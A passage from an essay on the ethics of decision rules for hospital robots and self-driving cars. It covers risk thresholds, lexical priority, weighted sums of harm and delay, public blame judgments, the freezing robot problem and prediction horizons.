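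Another reply is to discount the risk to the rider without a helmet because he accepted it. If the discount is *r*, the car will spare the careful rider only if 0.4 × (1 − *r*) is less than 0.2, so *r* must exceed 0.5. The car would have to count the other rider's life at less than half its normal value because he wore no helmet, which seems far too harsh. The car may also misjudge responsibility. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that someone who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing danger.

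Programming that steers towards riders with helmets would not be justified under the German commission's argument about equal benefit. It does not reduce everyone's risk equally, because it helps riders without helmets at the expense of those who wear them. The commission's ban on distinguishing people by personal features is less useful here, because it does not mention equipment.

### Braking by default

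Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, thinks a car should normally avoid these comparisons by braking in its lane. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral student. Swerving may put the car in the path of someone it has not detected, or take it off the road, where it has less control. The car also cannot always tell how many people are in front of it, and children are harder for its sensors to detect because they are small. A rule that minimises the number of victims may therefore use a wrong count, and the people left out may be those who most need protection.

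The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, R157, is similarly cautious. According to Hölzer, it lets a car swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, does not cause another collision, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to slow down more than it can manage. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is less specific. It requires a system that avoids and reduces harm, puts human life first, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

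A designer could make braking the default for avoidance, but would still need one of the other rules for rescue, because stopping does not help people in danger.

### How people judge the choice

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, asked whether people hold robots to the same standards as humans. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, they described a runaway train carrying four miners towards their deaths. A repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, could switch the train onto a side track, where it would kill one miner. Participants expected the robot, more strongly than the human, to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more for doing nothing. They generally considered it permissible for either to switch the train, but blamed the human more for switching it than for doing nothing.

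In follow-up studies published in 2016, Malle and colleagues found the same asymmetry for a mechanical-looking robot, but participants judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a person. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) compared participants in the United States and Japan and found similar patterns of blame.

This complicates the suggestion that leaving out rescue rules will be safer for manufacturers. If people know that a robot could have saved several lives and did nothing, they may blame it, or its maker, more than they would blame a human bystander. However, participants knew from the stories exactly what would happen. After a real accident, it may be unclear whether the robot could have helped.

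People's answers also depend on the options they get. The Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about self-driving cars, collected 40 million responses and found a strong preference for saving more lives, but participants had to choose one group or the other. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran a smaller study that added the option of treating both sides equally. Hölzer reports that the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. When the two sides differed in age, 61.1% chose equal treatment.

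The result for the number of lives is disputed. In their 2025 book on self-driving cars, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and thinks Paulo and Kirchmair swapped the two figures. If he is right, most participants chose equal treatment when it was offered, which is closer to Taurek's view than to Parfit's.

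Even then, it is unclear what those participants would want a robot to do. Equal treatment could mean tossing a coin, braking, or ignoring the numbers in some other way, and these have very different results. A survey for a hospital would have to describe each option separately and tell people that tossing a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five leads to three deaths on average, while saving the five leads to one.

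## How small a risk should stop the robot

In the choice between one fatal fall and three minor collisions, we assumed that the robot knew what would happen. Real forecasts give probabilities. Every action has some chance of hurting someone, even standing still in a corridor, where people may trip over the robot.

Suppose a hospital robot has two routes to a ward. The short one takes a minute and has a 1 in a million chance of injuring someone. The long one takes ten hours and has a 0.9 in a million chance. A strict priority rule that ranks actions by expected harm sends the robot the long way, because it considers delay only to break ties, and two probabilities calculated to many decimal places are almost never equal. On average, the long route prevents one injury every 10 million trips and adds about 11,400 years of delay over those trips.

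### Strict priority without certainty

Philosophers call a strict ranking of this kind lexical priority. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways of applying one to uncertain outcomes, and rejects them all:

- Any chance of the worse harm decides the matter. Almost every action has some chance of almost every result, so the theory becomes absurdly demanding. Someone who must never break a promise could do nothing, because any action might break a promise they have forgotten.
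- Only certain harm has priority. Hardly anything is certain, so the priority almost never applies. A robot with a valuable enough task could leave a woman to a 99% chance of falling.
- Harm has priority once its probability passes a threshold. Two actions can then be acceptable separately but forbidden together, even though neither affects the other.

If a death has an infinite harm score, a robot cannot rank a small risk of death below a large one. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith describes a doctor choosing between three medicines that will cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, a 1% and a minute chance of killing the patient. Any chance of an infinite harm has an infinite expected harm, so the three medicines come out equally bad. Scoring deaths separately and comparing them first, much as the filter of Dennis and colleagues puts humans before robots, correctly selects the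 third medicine. But it also forbids a short drive to fetch painkillers for a friend's headache, because the drive might kill someone.

### Small risks that add up

The usual fix is to have the robot ignore any risk below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, both routes to the ward count as safe and the robot takes the short one. Bremner and colleagues used distance thresholds for a similar purpose.

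Now suppose the robot makes a thousand trips, each with an independent 0.9 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone. Every trip passes. The chance of at least one injury is

1 − (1 − 0.00009)^1000 ≈ 0.086

or about 8.6%. The rule would never allow a single trip with that much risk, unless every alternative were at least as dangerous.

Jackson and Smith pressed this objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) with a case about two skiers, which Tarsney sets out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Each skier is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting him will prevent it. You believe that you may kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and you don't know whether either skier realises what he is doing. If the threshold is a 10% chance of innocence and each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent, you may shoot either one,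 considered separately. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 17%, so you may not shoot both. The rule would therefore seem to let you kill both skiers with two separate shots but not with a single bullet that hits them both.

A robot's software can run into this problem even on a single trip. Suppose a one-minute route has a 1% chance of a collision, spread evenly over the minute. An engine that checks each half-second separately makes 120 checks and finds a risk of about 0.84 in 10,000 each time. Each result is below the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the engine ignores a total risk a hundred times the threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses this kind of problem as partition sensitivity, because the verdict depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

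Martin Smith gives a simpler example. Someone takes a pill at random from a pile of 10 million, ten of which are poisoned, and the rule ignores any outcome less likely than 1 in 5 million. Taking a poisoned pill has a probability of 1 in a million, so it counts as a single outcome, but if each poisoned pill is treated as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million and the rule ignores them all.

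It is also hard to see what would make any particular threshold the right one. Just above it, the robot must again take the ten-hour route, while just below it, saving a few seconds justifies the risk. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold instead of choosing one. He rules out an option if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In the simplest case, if keeping a promise ranks above every ordinary benefit and breaking one ranks below every ordinary loss, this rule forbids acting against a possible promise when there is at least a 50% chance that you made it. He concedes that this seems much too lax for a judge who may be punishing an innocent person, and treats it as a minimum standard. No hospital would accept a 49% chance of injury, so a robot's designer would still need another basis for a stricter threshold.

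### What the replies cost

One reply is to apply the threshold to a whole policy. The thousand trips together carry an 8.6% risk, so the policy fails. To keep the total below 1 in 10,000, each trip would have to carry a risk of less than about 1 in 10 million, and for ten thousand trips the limit would be ten times lower. Huemer similarly points out that courts using even a very cautious standard of proof will convict someone innocent over millions of cases, so the policy version forbids almost any criminal justice system in a large society.

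Counting only one agent's past risks also leads to absurd results. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need stronger evidence in its next case than a new jury would. A robot would have to be more careful in the afternoon because it had used up its risk allowance in the morning, and the hospital could get a new allowance by buying a second robot.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend thresholds by basing the prohibition on what each individual can object to. If the thousand trips endanger a thousand different people, nobody faces a risk above 0.9 in 10,000, and the risks to others don't strengthen anyone's complaint. This seems closer to how people think about traffic. The argument doesn't cover the night porter who meets the robot on every trip, because he bears the whole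 8.6% risk himself.

Huemer objects that limits on the risk to each person can favour much worse actions. In his example, a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities, picked at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a limit of 10% per person, he has to destroy a city. Likewise, a hospital with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have to reject a program that exposed one porter to a risk of 1.1 in 10,000, but could accept one that exposed 100,000 visitors to a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 each and would injure about nine of them.

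Tarsney's own reply is to judge each choice separately and allow any combination of permissible choices. He tests this on an agent with a thousand buttons. Pressing each button saves ten people but has a 1% chance of killing one other, innocent person, so pressing all of them is almost certain to kill somebody. A master button has the same effect as pressing all the others. On Tarsney's view, the agent may press the master button while the separate buttons exist, because doing so carries out a thousand separate choices, but not if the master button is the only one. He accepts this as the least implausible implication for someone who believes in absolute prohibitions. It would mean that a hospital dispatcher could approve a thousand trips with one click only if the software also let him approve them individually.

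Martin Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how much explanation the outcome would need. A fatal crash on a short drive in a sound car with a sober driver would need a special explanation, such as brakes that someone had tampered with. Drawing a poisoned pill at random from a pile would not, however many harmless pills the pile contained. Dividing an outcome into smaller parts does not make it need more explanation, so his proposal handles the pills and the half-seconds. It handles the thousand trips less well, because "one or the other happens" needs only as much explanation as whichever is easier to explain. If an accident on one trip would need enough explanation to be ignored, so would an accident somewhere in a thousand equally safe trips, and the robot's designer may disregard the 8.6% risk.

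Huemer prefers to give up strict priority and multiply the probability of harm by a finite weight, as the weighted-sum rule does. This removes the need for a threshold, and dividing the risk into trips or half-seconds doesn't change the total.

### When the task is valuable enough

The weighted sum fails in the opposite direction, because it can let short delays to many people outweigh a serious risk to one. With a weight of 150 seconds per point and a score of 10,000 for a death, a 10% chance of killing someone counts as 150 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 150,000 seconds. Suppose the robot is carrying a part that will restart a hospital's booking system, and 3,000 people are waiting. Each minute of delay adds up to 180,000 seconds across all of them. The rule therefore sends the robot past a man on a ladder, with a 10% chance of killing him, to save the people waiting one minute each, even though he isn't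 one of them and gains nothing.

Raising the weight tenfold would protect him until 25,000 people were waiting. With any finite weight, enough short delays will outweigh a serious risk to one person.

The designer could refuse to add up trivial losses when someone's life is at stake, as Scanlon does for the technician trapped at the television station. But every trip carries some tiny risk to someone's life. If the exclusion covers risks that small, the robot takes the ten-hour route. Otherwise, someone has to choose the probability at which the exclusion starts to apply.

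The most workable compromise is probably to cap the risk to any one person and weigh the risks below the cap. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues has such a cap, but it measures a path's risk by the highest risk at any point, which leaves out risk that builds up along the path. Applying the cap to each person's total risk over a year would protect the night porter better than applying it to each trip. The cap is still arbitrary, and Huemer's objection applies near it, but weighing the risks below it would at least count the nine injured visitors.

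### The frozen robot

Caution can also leave the robot with nowhere to go. A woman walking at 1.3 metres a second down the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide could reach either wall in about 1.2 seconds. A planner that avoids everywhere she could be will treat the whole corridor as blocked, and a few people in an open hall have the same effect. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem, and Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause tackled it in *Unfreezing the robot*.

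*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot that knew exactly where everyone would go could still freeze if it had no model of how people and robots cooperate. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap wide enough for the robot until it edges forward and people make room, and a forecast that treats their paths as fixed will not include that gap.

Planners that model people's reactions can use such gaps, but *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that these planners' collision constraints may fail when someone behaves in a way the model doesn't account for. Worst-case planning avoids this problem as long as people move within the limits it assumes, but it makes the robot freeze more often.

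A robot can also keep away from crowds. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, predicted the zones where a robot might freeze and steered around them, which reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. *A Lightweight Crowd Model for Robot Social Navigation* (2025) scored possible routes by how much they would intrude on a predicted crowd. The planner scored routes more accurately, but the routes it chose were only marginally less intrusive in practice. Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, predict congestion and plan a robot's whole tour of a building around it, replanning as new people appear. These methods help a robot deliver a parcel but do little for a rescue, because the person in danger may be in the middle of the crowd.

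Many planners penalize entering people's space instead of prohibiting it. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (Mundane, 2026) gave closeness to people's predicted positions a weight of 1,000,000 and distance from the goal a weight of 1,000. The simulated robot looked 4 seconds ahead and had 20 seconds to reach a goal 14 metres away. The comparison planner treated people as obstacles fixed at their current positions.

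| People in the corridor | Collisions, comparison planner | Collisions, predictive planner | Runs out of time, predictive planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0% | 7% |
| 4 | 71% | 0% | 22% |
| 7 | 82% | 0% | 59% |

Each row covers 100 trials per planner. The predictive planner never hit anyone, but with seven people it missed the deadline in more than half the trials. Its average path grew from 14.4 to 18.8 metres, which suggests that it spent much of the time going around people rather than standing still. The simulated people walked in straight lines or circles, exactly as the planner assumed, so real crowds would probably be harder. Even in these conditions, 300 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 1%.

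*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty to find a path and then checks that path separately. The check adds a safety margin around each person's predicted position, and the margin grows when recent forecasts have been wrong too often. If the path fails, the robot tries a short list of alternatives, such as holding still or slowing down, and brakes if those fail too. The software also records every moment when no action, including braking, passed the check.

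There is a proven limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone in the long run. The limit is an acceptable rate that the designer has to choose, plus the rate at which the robot fails to track someone, plus the rate at which no action passes the check. In a packed corridor, the last term could be most of the total. The proof therefore gives little protection where the robot is most likely to freeze, but the hospital can at least see from the log how often no action passed the check.

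### People who know the robot will yield

A robot that always gives way also changes how people behave. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) models a crossing as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car, in which each does better if the other gives way. He explains in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians today usually wait even when they have the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or not looking. If a car is certain to stop when it has room to, they can walk out in front of it. He expects this to slow automated cars in towns, which might discourage people from adopting them, but thinks it could also encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking.

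This prediction comes from game theory, not field evidence, so it shows that pedestrians would have an incentive to step out but not how many would. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball also notes that people must first be able to tell which cars are automated, and may keep waiting while automated and ordinary cars share the road. A field study could compare how often people step out in front of marked automated cars and ordinary ones.

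People could also exploit a rescue rule to keep the robot from its task. A bored teenager could walk towards the hole, wait for the robot to block him, step back and start again. A strict priority rule would keep the robot there for as long as he continued. The weighted sum might do no better, because each interruption delays the task by perhaps ten seconds, which is minor compared with a fatal fall, and the rule ignores earlier delays. The robot could learn to expect this teenager to stop at the edge, but it would then be slower to help him if he slipped.

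### A duty that never ends

A rule that gives preventing harm strict priority, with no risk threshold, can keep a robot from its task even when nobody is trying to trick it. In a hospital, some patient nearby is nearly always unsteady on his feet, and a robot beside him could make a fall slightly less likely. Under this rule, that slight reduction in risk is enough to keep the robot from its delivery all day.

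Weighing risk against delay keeps the robot on its task only if the numbers assigned to harm are small. With a weight of 150 and a score of 10,000 for a death, removing a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fall is worth a delay of 150 seconds. The robot will therefore spend two minutes walking a frail patient to his chair if that removes such a risk. It will do the same for the next frail patient it meets, and after 30 patients the linen is an hour late, although every decision followed the rule. With the original score of 10 for a death, removing the same risk is worth only 0.15 seconds and the robot drives on, but that score makes a death count for far too little.

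When moral philosophers call a theory too demanding, they often mean that it leaves people no room for their own lives. If a robot follows such a theory, the people waiting for it lose out, and they may have as good a claim to its help as the patients in the corridor.

A consequentialist can reply that if the robot does more good by walking with patients, the hospital should assign it to that and send the linen some other way. This seems right, but that decision belongs to someone who can see the whole ward, and the robot decides about one patient at a time. A penalty for delay that grows faster the longer the robot is delayed would eventually make it resume its delivery, and would also limit what the teenager could do.

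### Where the forecast stops

In practice, the prediction horizon already limits the robot's duty to prevent harm. With a horizon of 10 seconds, a robot reacts to a woman walking towards the hole only once she is within about 13 metres of it, because until then her fall does not appear in the forecast. With the 4-second horizon in Mundane's simulation, the distance would be about 5 metres.

The distance of 13 metres has no moral significance. Winfield and colleagues chose their horizon partly because of computing time, so a faster laptop would have given the robot a wider duty to rescue people, even though the people and the dangers would have been the same. Similarly, a nurse who knew that a patient would fall in 12 seconds would not be excused from helping because she only thinks 10 seconds ahead.

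The horizon is a rough way of ignoring unreliable forecasts, and it works for people's movements, which are hard to predict far ahead. But some later harms are easier to predict than the next few steps of a crowd. If someone has left a lift shaft open beside a busy corridor, a fall at some point during the day may be quite likely, even though nobody is walking towards it now. The child with his grandmother's pill in his mouth may look well for the next 10 seconds.

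A short forecast horizon also divides risk into small pieces, as the half-second checks do. Suppose a confused patient has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling in any 10 seconds. If the robot forecasts 10 seconds ahead and its threshold for stopping is 1 in 10,000, it never leaves its task to help him. An eight-hour night contains 2,880 such periods, so his chance of falling during the night is about 2.8%.

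Extending the horizon to eight hours would make the robot notice him, but it would also notice every other patient on the ward and again never finish a delivery. It would do better to tell a nurse about him once and report the open shaft to the maintenance staff. Each message takes only a moment and doesn't require the robot to stay, so even a small reduction in risk can justify sending it. But the robot can send such messages only if its designers let it consider harms beyond its next few seconds of movement.
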